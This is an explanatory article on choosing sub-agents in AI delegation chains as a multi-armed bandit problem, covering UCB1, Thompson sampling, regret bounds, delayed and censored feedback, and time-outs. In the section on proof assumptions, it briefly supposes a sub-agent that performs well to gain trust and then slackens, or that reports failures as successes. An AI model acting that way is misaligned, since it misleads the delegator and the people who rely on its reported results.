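# Choosing sub-agents when success is seen only at the end of a delegation chain: which bandit guarantees hold

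## Choosing a sub-agent as a bandit problem, and what the guarantees assume

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web search or a code editor. One of those tools can be another agent. The agent that chooses who gets a task is the delegator, and the agent that receives it is a sub-agent. A sub-agent may execute the task itself or become a delegator by passing it on. The sequence of agents that the task goes through is a delegation chain.

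When a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to review a code change, Claude, the language model that runs the main conversation, compares the request with short written descriptions of the available sub-agents and gives the job to a reviewer. The reviewer sees only Claude's account of the task and some standing project files, not the earlier conversation. It may start a verifier for each problem it finds, and the verifiers can have sub-agents of their own, since the default settings allow three layers below the main conversation. Only the reviewer's summary returns to the main conversation. If a verifier confirms a bug that does not exist, the review is worse, and the summary may not show where the error arose.

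Other systems differ mostly in how deep the delegation can go and in who decides. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a design for research agents, the main agent likewise sees only a sub-agent's report, but sub-agents cannot delegate further. The agents in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) start copies of themselves, which can start more copies. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes five that support sub-agents. In one, OpenCode, the language model picks a specialist, such as one for building, planning or exploring, from a list the developers fixed in advance.

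According to its documentation, Claude Code chooses a sub-agent based on the request, the sub-agents' descriptions and the current context. Past successes and failures are not among the listed grounds. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegators should also keep updating their estimates of each agent's chance of success as results come in. But if a delegator gives most tasks to the sub-agent that has done best so far, it will have few results for the others, and one of them may be better.

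### The bandit problem

Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own unknown payout rate, and must decide which arm to pull next. In medicine, the arms are treatments, and one must be chosen for each new patient. The first bandit algorithm appeared in a 1933 paper by Thompson on that medical question, according to *Thompson Sampling* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2012). In delegation, the arms are sub-agents, each pull assigns a task, and the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

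Write μᵢ for the success rate of arm i and μ* for the highest success rate among all the arms. The gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ. If Tᵢ(n) is the number of tasks, out of the first n, that go to arm i, then the regret after n tasks is

regret(n) = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Tᵢ(n)],

where E stands for the average over all the ways chance could play out. Regret is the expected number of successes lost by not having used the best arm from the start. With two sub-agents that succeed 55% and 45% of the time, a delegator that sends 200 of its first 1,000 tasks to the worse one has a regret of 200 × 0.1 = 20 successes. Bounding regret therefore comes down to counting the tasks that go to inferior arms, which is how the proofs proceed.

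Always picking the arm with the best average so far can fail badly. Suppose sub-agent P succeeds on its first task and sub-agent Q fails on its first. Q's average is now zero and P's can never fall to zero, so the delegator never tries Q again. If Q is the better agent, the delegator loses the gap between their success rates on every later task, and regret grows in proportion to n.

Picking at random on a fixed share of tasks fixes this, but the losses never stop. With two agents, a gap of 0.1 and one random pick in ten, about one task in twenty keeps going to the worse agent, which loses 5 successes per 1,000 tasks. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, show that regret grows only logarithmically if the share of random picks shrinks like 1/n. However, their version of the rule requires a lower bound on the smallest gap in advance,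 and in their experiments its performance fell quickly when they tuned it badly. UCB1, the rule the paper is best known for, doesn't require this bound.

### UCB1 by hand

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The delegator first gives every arm one task. After that, with t tasks done in total and nᵢ of them done by arm i, it computes an index for each arm,

index of i = (average result of i) + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

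and gives the next task to the arm with the highest index. The square root is a bonus for having been tried little. It shrinks each time arm i gets a task and creeps up, very slowly, while other arms get them.

This example continues with P and Q from above. After two tasks, P has one success and Q has one failure. The results in the last column are made up for illustration.

| Task | Record of P | Index of P | Record of Q | Index of Q | UCB1 picks | Result |
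| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 + 1.18 = 2.18 | 0 of 1 | 0.00 + 1.18 = 1.18 | P | failure |
| 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 + 1.05 = 1.55 | 0 of 1 | 0.00 + 1.48 = 1.48 | P | success |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 | 0 of 1 | 0.00 + 1.67 = 1.67 | Q | success |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.70 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 + 1.27 = 1.77 | Q | failure |

At task 5 the delegator chooses Q again, even though Q failed its only task so far. One failure is weak evidence, and Q's bonus now outweighs P's better average. For the first few dozen tasks, the bonuses are also much larger than any plausible difference between two agents' success rates, so UCB1 mostly alternates between them.

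### Thompson sampling by hand

Thompson sampling uses randomness to explore. The delegator represents its belief about each arm's success rate as a probability distribution, draws one rate from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm that has been tried only a few times has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets a task.

For results that are either success or failure, the convenient family of beliefs is the Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) lives on the numbers between 0 and 1, has a density proportional to x^(α−1) · (1−x)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α+β), and becomes narrower as α and β grow. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, set out the steps:

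1. Start every arm at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely.
2. For an arm with S successes and F failures, hold the belief Beta(S+1, F+1).
3. Draw one number from each arm's belief and give the task to the arm with the highest number.
4. Add one to that arm's S or F, according to the result, and repeat.

Before task 3 in the table, P has one success, so the belief about P is Beta(2, 1), with density 2x and mean 2/3. Q has one failure, so the belief about Q is Beta(1, 2), with density 2(1−x) and mean 1/3. If Thompson sampling draws 0.71 for P and 0.38 for Q, P gets the task. The probability that Q's draw is higher is the integral of 2(1−y) · y² from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Given the records in the table, Thompson sampling would pick Q with a probability of 30% at task 4, 20% at task 5 and 37% at task 6, whereas the record fully determines UCB1's choice.

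Real tasks often end in partial success. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) repeats a standard fix, in which the algorithm records a result of 0.7, for example, as a success with probability 0.7 and as a failure otherwise.

### The logarithmic guarantees

The UCB1 theorem of Auer and colleagues holds after any number n of tasks and for any results between 0 and 1:

regret(n) ≤ Σ (8 ln n / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δᵢ,

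with both sums running over the inferior arms. The second term is a small constant. Everything of interest is in the first, and in particular in the logarithm: going from a thousand tasks to a million only doubles ln n, so the loss per task sinks towards zero. The gap sits in the denominator because two nearly equal agents are hard to tell apart. Each mistaken choice between them costs little, but the number of tasks it takes to separate them grows like 1/Δ², and the second effect wins.

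No sensible rule can beat logarithmic growth. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, in the long run, an inferior arm i must receive at least ln n / d(μᵢ, μ*) tasks, where for success-or-failure results

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly evidence accumulates that an arm has success rate p and not q. A rule is "sensible" if it does reasonably well whatever the success rates are. The result covers only such rules, because a delegator that always picks P has no regret when P is best.

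For agents with success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence d is about 0.020, so the Lai–Robbins lower bound on regret is about 5 ln n. The UCB1 upper bound for the same pair is 80 ln n. Auer and colleagues note that d is never smaller than 2Δ², so the UCB1 constant is always at least 16 times the Lai–Robbins one. Their more complicated rule, UCB2, nearly eliminates this difference in the leading term, but its additive constant grows without bound as the leading term improves.

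Proofs for Thompson sampling came much later than the algorithm. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) contained the first logarithmic bound, and a year later Kaufmann and colleagues matched the Lai–Robbins rate for success-or-failure results. Agrawal and Goyal then proved, by a simpler route, that for any ε between 0 and 1

regret(n) ≤ (1+ε) · Σ (Δᵢ ln n / d(μᵢ, μ*)) + O(K/ε²),

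where K is the number of arms. So the leading term can come as close as one likes to the floor. The O(·) hides a constant that depends on the success rates, which means that nobody can put actual numbers into this bound in the way one can with UCB1's.

Both algorithms also guarantee regret of at most order √(K n ln n), whatever the gaps are, and no algorithm can improve on order √(K n) in the worst case. This guarantee is weaker than the logarithmic bounds, but it is useful because a delegator never knows its gaps in advance, and the logarithmic bounds become useless as a gap goes to zero.

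### The proof, and the four assumptions in it

The argument behind the UCB1 bound is short, and its steps show exactly what a delegation chain can break. Take one inferior arm i and ask how it could ever win a comparison with the best arm. With c(t, s) = √(2 ln t / s) as the bonus of an arm that has done s tasks, arm i can have the higher index only if at least one of these holds:

- The best arm has been unlucky, and its average lies below μ* by at least its bonus.
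- Arm i has been lucky, and its average lies above μᵢ by at least its bonus.
- Arm i has done so few tasks that twice its bonus is still larger than the gap.

If none of the three holds, the best arm's index is above μ* and arm i's index is below μᵢ + 2c, which is at most μ*. So the algorithm does not choose arm i.

The last condition is pure arithmetic. Twice the bonus is at most Δᵢ as soon as s reaches 8 ln n / Δᵢ², and after that many tasks it can no longer be the reason for choosing arm i. The two kinds of luck are rare. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of each at no more than t⁻⁴ for any given number of tasks per arm. Summing over all the possible numbers of tasks, and then over all t, gives at most π²/3. Altogether

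E[Tᵢ(n)] ≤ 8 ln n / Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3,

and multiplying by the gap and adding up the inferior arms gives the theorem. The lecture notes *bandit theory part i* (2016) compress the idea into one line: with high probability, an arm that has done 8 ln n / Δᵢ² tasks has an index below the best arm's true success rate, while the best arm's index stays above it.

One assumption is that each result arrives before the next choice. Agrawal and Goyal include it in their definition of the problem: "The reward is observed immediately after playing the arm." The UCB1 proof assumes it implicitly, by using the same number s for the tasks that arm i has received and the results in its average. When some delegated tasks have not yet returned results, these two counts differ, and an arm can receive many more tasks before its bonus shrinks. This is common in delegation chains, since every handover adds waiting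 time.

The proof also assumes that each result belongs to the arm chosen. The index of arm i must average only arm i's own results, because the Chernoff–Hoeffding step compares that average with μᵢ. Once a sub-agent passes a task on, the outcome depends on choices further down the chain, and the delegator may be unable to trace it to any one of them.

The arm must also be stationary, meaning that its success rate does not change over time. Auer and colleagues remark that the theorem does not need the independence assumed in its textbook statement, either within an arm or between arms, as long as the expected value of the next result from arm i, given all its earlier results, is always μᵢ. The guarantee therefore still holds when there is some dependence between sub-agents, for instance because they run on the same language model. It does not hold when a success rate drifts, as it does for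 a sub-agent that is still learning whom to delegate to. The paper lists removing the stationarity assumption as an open extension.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody shapes the results to get chosen. The theorem doesn't state this assumption because slot machines have no stake in who plays them. If a sub-agent works hard until the delegator trusts it and then slackens, its expected result depends on its own history, which violates the condition in the previous paragraph. A sub-agent that reports a failure as a success causes a more basic problem, because the index would count reported successes while regret counts real ones.

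The Thompson sampling proofs use a different method, which bounds the chance of picking an inferior arm by a multiple of the chance of picking the best one, but they assume the same model. Success rates are fixed, results are immediate, and each arm has a counter that is updated only by that arm's own results.

### How little the bound is worth at small numbers

Even when all four assumptions hold, the UCB1 bound is uninformative until the number of tasks, n, is large. A delegator that always chose the worse of two agents would lose Δ · n successes, and no rule can lose more. With a gap of 0.1, this maximum loss is 0.1n and the UCB1 bound is 80 ln n + 0.43, which falls below the maximum only at about 7,100 tasks.

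| Tasks | Loss from always using the worse agent | UCB1 bound | Rough estimate of UCB1's actual regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 369 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 553 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 737 | 88 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 921 | 173 |

With a larger gap, the bound falls below the trivial limit sooner, at about 570 tasks for a gap of 0.3. With more sub-agents, it takes longer. If there are ten sub-agents and nine are worse than the best by 0.1, the sum in the bound has nine terms while the trivial limit is unchanged, so the crossing comes at roughly 81,500 tasks. Few delegators will assign that many comparable tasks before someone replaces the models behind the sub-agents.

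All this concerns the bound. Actual regret is usually much lower, and it has to be lower in the first two rows, where the bound exceeds what any rule could lose. The estimates in the last column come from a simple argument. UCB1 always picks the higher index, so over time it keeps the two indexes about level. If both averages sat exactly at the true success rates, the number s of tasks going to the worse agent would solve

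√(2 ln n / s) − √(2 ln n / (n−s)) = 0.1,

which for 10,000 tasks gives s ≈ 880 and a regret of about 88. This leaves luck out altogether, so only the order of magnitude deserves any trust.

Experiments give similar results. Agrawal and Goyal cite tests in which the regret of Thompson sampling was comparable to the Lai–Robbins lower bound. Auer and colleagues tested several rules on seven sets of success rates, including the pair 0.55 and 0.45, and averaged the results over 100 runs of 100,000 plays each. UCB1-Tuned, a variant that adjusts the bonus to how much an arm's results vary, did substantially better than UCB1 on nearly all of the sets, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

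Even without a delegation chain, the UCB1 theorem offers no useful protection to a delegator with a few hundred tasks and a small gap. It does establish that losses build up more and more slowly over time, and that the delegator ends up using the best agent nearly all the time. When an assumption fails, whether this still happens matters more than a change in the constant, unless that change is enormous.

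### Two kinds of chain, and a running example

A delegation chain can be pass-through or serial, and the delegator's problem differs between the two. In a pass-through chain, every agent but the last hands on the whole task, and the last one executes it. The earlier agents influence the result only through whom they choose, so the chain's success rate is that of its last agent. In a serial chain, each agent does part of the task, and the task succeeds only if every part does. If each agent independently gets its part right 90% of the time, a chain of three agents succeeds 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, and a chain of ten succeeds 35% of the time.

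The code review from the beginning is closer to a serial chain, because the reviewer and its verifiers all contribute to the result. So is the case that Tomašev and colleagues discuss, in which agent A delegates to B and B sub-delegates a part of the task to C. Some designers rule out pass-through chains on purpose. In the system that *LCM* (2026) describes, an agent that wants to start a single sub-agent must state which part of the work it is keeping, and if it would hand over its entire responsibility, the system refuses and tells it to do the work itself. The purpose is to stop agents from delegating without end. (What Claude Code's documentation means by chaining sub-agents is different again. There the main conversation calls one sub-agent after another and sees each result before it makes the next call, so no sub-agent delegates onward.)

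The feedback the delegator gets matters as much as the form of the chain. With per-step feedback, which the bandit literature calls semi-bandit feedback, it sees a separate result for each agent. With end-of-chain feedback, it sees one result for the whole chain, after the last agent has finished.

Pass-through chains are the simpler of the two to analyse, and the running example is one from Oren (2023), *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (MAB is short for multi-armed bandit). Agent a has a task and can give it to b or to c. Agent b can pass it to d or to e, while c can pass it only to f. Whichever of d, e and f receives the task executes it, and the task succeeds or fails as a whole. Having only the agents at the end of a chain do any work doesn't make the model less general, because Oren adds a virtual copy of any agent that could also keep the task to the end of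 the network, and delegating to the copy represents keeping the task.

Oren only ranks the three executing agents, with e the most likely to succeed, then f, then d. From here on, we assume success rates of 0.9 for e, 0.7 for f and 0.4 for d.

| Route | Who has a choice | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a → b → d | a, then b | 0.4 |
| a → b → e | a, then b | 0.9 |
| a → c → f | a only | 0.7 |

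The depth of a chain is the number of delegation choices between the first delegator and the agent that executes, so routes through b have depth two and the route through c has depth one. Oren lets every agent see the whole network. Suppose instead that a gets only end-of-chain feedback and runs UCB1 with b and c as its arms. Arm c is an ordinary arm with a success rate of 70%. Arm b's success rate ranges from 40% to 90% depending on how often b picks e, and a cannot see those picks.

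## Results that arrive late

Suppose that agent b in the running example always picks e. Agent a then chooses between two stationary arms, b with a success rate of 90% and c with 70%. Agent a knows which arm produced each result, but the results arrive late. If a hands out a task every six minutes and each result takes four hours, a makes 40 choices before it learns how the first one turned out.

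Those 40 tasks are outstanding, meaning that a has delegated them but their results have not yet come back. The theory measures delay by the number of outstanding tasks rather than elapsed time. A delegator with one task a day and the same four-hour wait gets each result before its next choice, so the delay does no harm.

### Running UCB1 on whatever has arrived

The obvious repair is to apply UCB1 to the results that have come in and ignore the rest. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, call this rule Delayed-UCB1. The index becomes

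index of i = (average of the results received from i) + √(2 ln t / sᵢ),

where sᵢ counts the results received from arm i and not the tasks sent to it. An arm with twelve tasks and two results gets the large bonus that goes with two results. The regret of this rule satisfies

regret(n) ≤ Σ (8 ln n / Δᵢ + 3.5 Δᵢ) + Σ Δᵢ · E[Gᵢ],

where Gᵢ is the largest number of tasks that arm i has outstanding at any moment. The first sum is the UCB1 bound again, with a slightly different constant. The second sum is the price of delay. With a fixed delay it doesn't grow with n at all, so the loss per task still sinks towards zero.

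Delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it because old evidence about a stationary arm remains valid. In the UCB1 proof, the delegator stops choosing an inferior arm, apart from rare chance results, once it has 8 ln n / Δᵢ² results from that arm. Delay doesn't change this number, but by the time the last of these results arrives, the delegator has already sent the arm more tasks. There are at most Gᵢ of these extra tasks, and each adds Δᵢ to the regret on average. After that, the delegator knows as much about the arm as one that got its results promptly.

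Joulani and colleagues prove the same thing for any bandit algorithm that works on stationary arms. They keep a queue of returned results for each arm. When the algorithm picks arm i, it gets a stored result from that arm's queue if there is one. If the queue is empty, real tasks keep going to arm i until a result comes in. The algorithm therefore runs as if there were no delay, and the number of real tasks sent to arm i exceeds the number of times the algorithm picked it by at most Gᵢ. This works only if the delay is independent of the outcome, because the results that return early must be a fair sample of all of them.

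### What a four-hour chain costs

Take a delegator with four sub-agents, one of them the best and the others worse by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each task goes through four handovers of one hour each, and a new task arrives every six minutes, so 40 tasks are outstanding. In the worst case all 40 are with the same arm, which makes the penalty at most

40 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 24 lost successes.

That penalty is modest over 1,000 tasks. It is also informative, because UCB1 can incur a loss of this size, although the rest of the bound is still uninformative at so few tasks.

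*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows how delay adds to the regret of UCB1. UCB1 gives the next task to the arm with the highest index, and that index hardly moves until the arm's own results return, so the same arm can get up to 40 tasks in a row. When its results arrive, its bonus drops sharply, and another little-tried arm gets the next 40. If each of the three inferior arms has one such turn, the delegator loses 4 + 8 + 12 = 24 successes. The paper proves that with K arms and a fixed delay of d tasks, the extra regret of UCB1 can be of order K·d.

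Rotation avoids this. Under successive elimination, the delegator sends tasks to all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once the evidence against it is strong enough. To collect 100 results from each of four arms with a delay of 40, it needs about 440 tasks, while UCB1 may need 560. During the first 40 tasks each arm gets ten, and the loss is 10 × 0.6 = 6 successes instead of 24. No rule can do much better in general, since nothing distinguishes the arms before the first result arrives. However, the constant in front of the logarithm is much larger in the proof for successive elimination. In simulations with 20 arms, UCB1 did better when there was no delay, and successive elimination overtook it at a delay of around 200 tasks.

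A deeper chain loses more successes because results take longer to arrive. Each additional one-hour handover adds ten outstanding tasks, and therefore six lost successes under Delayed-UCB1 or 1.5 under rotation. A handover adds this delay even if the agent has only one option, as c does in the running example. The delays only add up, however, unlike the chances of failure, which compound along a serial chain.

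If the delays vary, the peak matters. Joulani and colleagues bound the expected peak of outstanding tasks by

m + 2 ln n + √(4 m ln n) + 1,

where m is the mean delay, counted in tasks. With a mean of 40 and 1,000 tasks this gives 88, and the penalty in the example rises to at most 53.

Delegators further down the chain are better off because they have fewer tasks outstanding at once. If the first delegator splits its tasks evenly over its four arms, each arm gets a task every 24 minutes and waits three hours for the result, so it has about eight tasks outstanding. But each arm also has only a quarter of the tasks to learn from.

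### Why random draws help

Thompson sampling needs no change to handle late results. The delegator updates its belief about an arm whenever a result arrives and keeps drawing from its current beliefs in the meantime. Take P and Q from the first table, where P has one success and Q one failure, and suppose that no further result arrives for 40 tasks. UCB1 gives all 40 to P, because both bonuses grow at the same pace and P stays ahead. Thompson sampling draws afresh for each task and picks Q with probability 1/6, so Q gets about seven of the 40, and the results that later arrive cover both agents. In the four-arm example, where the delegator starts with no results, Thompson sampling spreads the first 40 tasks about evenly, and its expected loss is again 6 successes.

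Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, gave the first regret bounds for this unmodified rule that hold whatever the distribution of the delays. The bound of Joulani and colleagues requires a finite average delay. Wu and Wager instead use quantiles: dᵢ(q) is the waiting time within which a share q of arm i's results come back. For two arms with a gap Δ, the regret is of order

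(ln n / Δ) · (1/q₁ + 1/q₂) + Δ · (d₁(q₁) + d₂(q₂)),

and this holds for any shares q₁ and q₂ one cares to pick. Suppose half of all results return within 40 tasks and the other half never do. The average delay is then infinite, but with both shares at one half, the logarithmic part merely doubles compared with prompt results and the delay part is Δ · 80. The proof requires that the delays be independent of the outcomes and of each other.

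This formula treats the gap as a fixed constant. The theorem behind it contains a term of 192 ln n / (q₁Δ²), which is at least 19,200 ln n for a gap of 0.1. That is more than a delegator could possibly lose until it has handed out nearly three million tasks, so the theorem shows how regret grows but gives no usable figure. Its delay term also grows in proportion to the number of arms, while the delay term for successive elimination grows only logarithmically or not at all, depending on the version.

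The simulations are much more encouraging than the constants. With 20 arms, a fixed delay of 250 tasks and 20,000 tasks in total, Thompson sampling had far lower regret than Delayed-UCB1 and successive elimination, and its regret levelled off much earlier. The difference was small without delay and widened as the delay grew. Thompson sampling also beat a variant of UCB that was given the true delay distribution. Wu and Wager also tried delays that their theorem doesn't cover, in which each arm works through a queue, so sending it more tasks makes it slower. Thompson sampling again did best in this setting, which resembles a busy sub-agent fairly closely. Thompson sampling looks like the sensible default for a delegator whose sub-agents are stationary and whose results arrive late but are reported honestly.

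### When success rates can change at will

If the arms' reward distributions change over time, a result can be out of date by the time it arrives. The extreme case in the bandit literature is adversarial rewards, where an opponent may choose the result of every arm at every step in advance. Regret is then the gap between the delegator's total reward and that of the single arm that would have done best over the whole period.

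Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running many copies of a bandit algorithm side by side. A copy waiting for its result sits idle while another makes the next choice. With 40 outstanding tasks this takes 41 copies, each of which handles a forty-first of the tasks. If one copy has regret √n after n tasks, the 41 together have 41 · √(n/41) = √(41n), so delay now multiplies the regret by √41, which is more than six.

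Later work replaced this with a bound of order √(Kn) + √D, where D is the sum of the delays of all tasks, and showed that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. If every result arrives 40 tasks late, D is 40n. Ignoring constants, the delay term is then 200 lost successes at 1,000 tasks and 632 at 10,000, whereas the stationary penalty stays at 24 or less. The loss per task still goes to zero, but much more slowly. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) finds the same √D penalty, up to logarithmic factors, when there are infinitely many arms and similar arms have similar success rates.

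A delegator seldom knows whether its rewards are stochastic or adversarial. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) presents the first algorithm that matches the known lower bounds in both cases, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm begins with successive elimination but still sends an occasional task to the arms it has eliminated. It tests these arms less and less often while their results stay consistent with earlier ones. If an eliminated arm starts to look much better than before, the tests become more frequent, and after enough such detections the algorithm switches permanently to one designed for adversarial rewards.

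On stationary arms, its delay penalty is the peak number of outstanding tasks times the average gap, up to a factor of ln K. In the four-arm example that is 40 × 0.15 = 6, the same as for plain rotation. The proof covers arbitrary delays, but each task's delay must not depend on which arm the delegator picks. Delegation may not meet this condition, because one sub-agent may do the job itself while another passes it through three more sub-agents.

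### Slow sub-agents and time-outs

A difference in speed between arms is harmless by itself if failures are reported as reliably as successes. A slow arm then has fewer results, but they are representative, and Delayed-UCB1 gives the arm a larger bonus because it has fewer. According to Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, the extra regret from such random delays is of the order of the slowest arm's average delay. They prove the same extra regret for linear bandits, in which each arm has a list of features and a result from one arm also gives information about similar arms. A delegator could describe its sub-agents by features such as their language model and their tools. For stationary arms whose delays follow no pattern and differ from arm to arm, the extra regret they give is the largest number of tasks outstanding at once, up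 to a logarithmic factor.

The trouble starts when silence has to stand for failure. The standard example is advertising, where a customer who decides not to buy never sends a message about it. A sub-agent that crashes or gets stuck in a loop is in the same position. Statisticians call such data censored. Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, point out that the average the delegator sees is then

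(share of results that have arrived) × (true success rate),

and that it can't tell the two factors apart. In the extreme case, an arm that always succeeds and never reports produces the same data as an arm that always fails.

Most systems deal with silence by means of a time-out, after which they record a failure. Suppose that b, with its success rate of 90%, takes four hours on average, that c, with 70%, takes one hour, and that the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. The delegator then sees these success rates in the long run:

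| Time-out | b's results in time | b appears to succeed | c's results in time | c appears to succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 39% | 35% | 86% | 61% |
| 4 hours | 63% | 57% | 98% | 69% |
| 6 hours | 78% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 8 hours | 86% | 78% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 95% | 86% | 100% | 70% |

With a time-out of two or four hours, the better agent looks worse, and more data reinforces the error. The delegator settles on c and loses an average of 0.2 successes per task, or 200 per 1,000 tasks. Regret grows in proportion to n, as it does for a rule that never explores. None of the bounds above applies, because UCB1 is maximizing the successes that arrive before the time-out rather than all successes.

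*Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) analyses time-outs for arms that share one delay distribution. The cut-off multiplies every observed success rate by the same factor τ, the share of results that arrive in time. The arms stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink, and the worst-case regret of any rule is at least of order √(Kn/τ). A time-out of twice the average delay guarantees that τ is at least one half. A longer time-out lets more results count, but the regret bound includes a term proportional to the time-out.

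This rule of thumb is not safe when speeds differ, because it guarantees only that half of b's results arrive in time. If only half did, b would appear to succeed 45% of the time and would rank below c. Twice b's average delay is eight hours, which happens to be enough in the table.

PatientBandits, the algorithm of Manegueu and colleagues, adds a second bonus for successes that may not have arrived yet. It must be given in advance a number α such that, even for the slowest arm, at most a share m^(−α) of the results take longer than m tasks. Regret then grows logarithmically again, but the bound has an additional term that depends heavily on α. With a gap of 0.1, this term is 80 for α = 0.5. For α = 0.2, where a quarter of the results may still be missing after 1,000 tasks, it is 80⁴, or about 41 million. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because for any α below one half, the worst-case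 regret of every algorithm is at least of order n^(1−α).

These problems disappear if the delegator can see which tasks have returned results and leaves the others out of the average. Lancewicki and colleagues treat this as packet loss, a term for messages lost in a computer network. If a share p of the results arrives at once and the rest never arrives, the regret of successive elimination grows only by a factor of 1/p. So it helps a great deal if each sub-agent explicitly reports its failures. But leaving out the unreported tasks is fair only if failures are no more likely than successes to go unreported.

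### When the outcome affects the wait

That condition is doubtful for sub-agents, because a failing one may retry until it exhausts its budget, so its failures arrive later than its successes. If an agent gets ten tasks an hour, succeeds at half of them, and reports each success after one hour and each failure after four, every result the delegator sees in the first four hours is a success. After eight hours the delegator has seen 35 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 64%, and after a full day the observed rate is still 53%.

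The bias fades in this example, but a decision based on it may be permanent. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated three arms in which the successes of the best arm and the failures of the other two came 5,000 tasks late. Standard successive elimination permanently discarded the best arm, so its regret grew in proportion to n. UCB favoured the inferior arms early on and never made up the loss. Wu and Wager report that unmodified Thompson sampling also had large regret in some settings of this kind.

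To correct for this, the delegator can count every outstanding task as a success when computing the upper confidence limit and as a failure when computing the lower one. After eight hours, the agent above has received 80 tasks, of which 25 are outstanding. Its success rate therefore lies between 35/80 = 44% and 60/80 = 75%, before allowing for chance. This range is wide, but it contains the true rate of 50%, while the plain average of the returned results is too high at 64%. With this change, successive elimination has a regret bound in which delay is again only an added term.

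The penalty is heavier, though, when delay depends on the outcome. If the two are independent, the delegator needs only the first half of the results to come back. Here it has to wait for a share of 1 − Δ/4 of them, which is 95% for a gap Δ of 0.2 and 97.5% for a gap of 0.1, so the penalty depends on the slowest few per cent. Some of this penalty is unavoidable, because Lancewicki and colleagues construct two situations with different best arms that look identical to any algorithm until the late results arrive. The penalty is larger still for arms with features, where Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour show that it grows with the square root of the number of features.

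The link between outcome and delay helps when the delegator cares only about speed. The delay is then the result, so the delegator learns something even before a task reports back, because a task that has been out for three hours must take at least that long. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the extra regret from delay then depends on the average delay of the fastest arm rather than on the longest possible delay. If the delegator instead wanted long delays, as a website does when it measures how long visitors stay, the extra regret would depend on the average delay of the second-slowest arm, because the two slowest arms look alike until one of them reports. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) extends the setting to arms with features, where the extra regret can be of the order of the maximum delay even if the best arm reports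 at once.

### Early signs of progress

Sub-agents can often give some sign of how a task is going long before it is finished. A coding agent might report after ten minutes whether its first draft compiles. Such a signal only has to predict the final result, not show which agent in the chain caused a failure.

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, work out when such signals provably help. In their model, the delegator chooses an arm, immediately sees one of S possible signals, and gets the result d tasks later. The result depends only on the signal. If each signal has a fixed success rate, the regret is of order √((K + min(S, d)) · n), up to logarithmic factors. If the success rates can change arbitrarily, it is of order √((K + d) · n), the same as without signals. With four arms, a delay of 40 and three signals, fixed success rates reduce the regret from order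 √(44n) to √(7n), a factor of about 2.5.

The algorithm waits for real results only until it has enough to estimate the average result for each signal. Once it has 40 results for tasks that gave the signal "compiles", it immediately uses their average, with a small correction for uncertainty, for every new task with that signal. In the example, at most 2 × 3 × 40 = 240 tasks have to wait, however long the delegator runs. The benefit disappears when there are too many different signals, because the algorithm has to estimate the average for each one separately. In a simulation with 14 signals and a delay of only four tasks, the algorithm did worse than one that ignored the signals.

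These rates apply when how often each arm produces each signal can change arbitrarily. There is less to gain when arms are stationary, because the four-arm delegator loses only 6 to 24 successes to delay. The exception is when the delay is so long that the important decisions come before the first result. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem at Spotify, which wanted to recommend new podcasts according to how much people would listen over the following 60 days. Its version of Thompson sampling updates its estimates with each day's listening, using data from older shows on how early listening predicts later listening. The regret bound improves as the early signals carry more information about the final outcome, measured as mutual information. If they carry none, it reduces to an ordinary bound for Thompson sampling with delay. In a live test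 at Spotify, the method clearly beat one without the early signals, and the company now uses it in production. The method needs data from comparable past cases, which a delegator with new sub-agents would not have.

In pass-through chains, the name of the agent that ends up with the task is an unusually good signal. In the running example, the result depends only on which of d, e and f executes the task, as the model of Esposito and colleagues requires. If handing a task on takes seconds and executing it takes hours, a could learn the name almost at once and, after enough results, use it to estimate each task's value. The guarantee would then hold even if arm b varied its picks over time, as long as the variation didn't depend on a's earlier actions. That condition would fail if b learned from the tasks a sends it.

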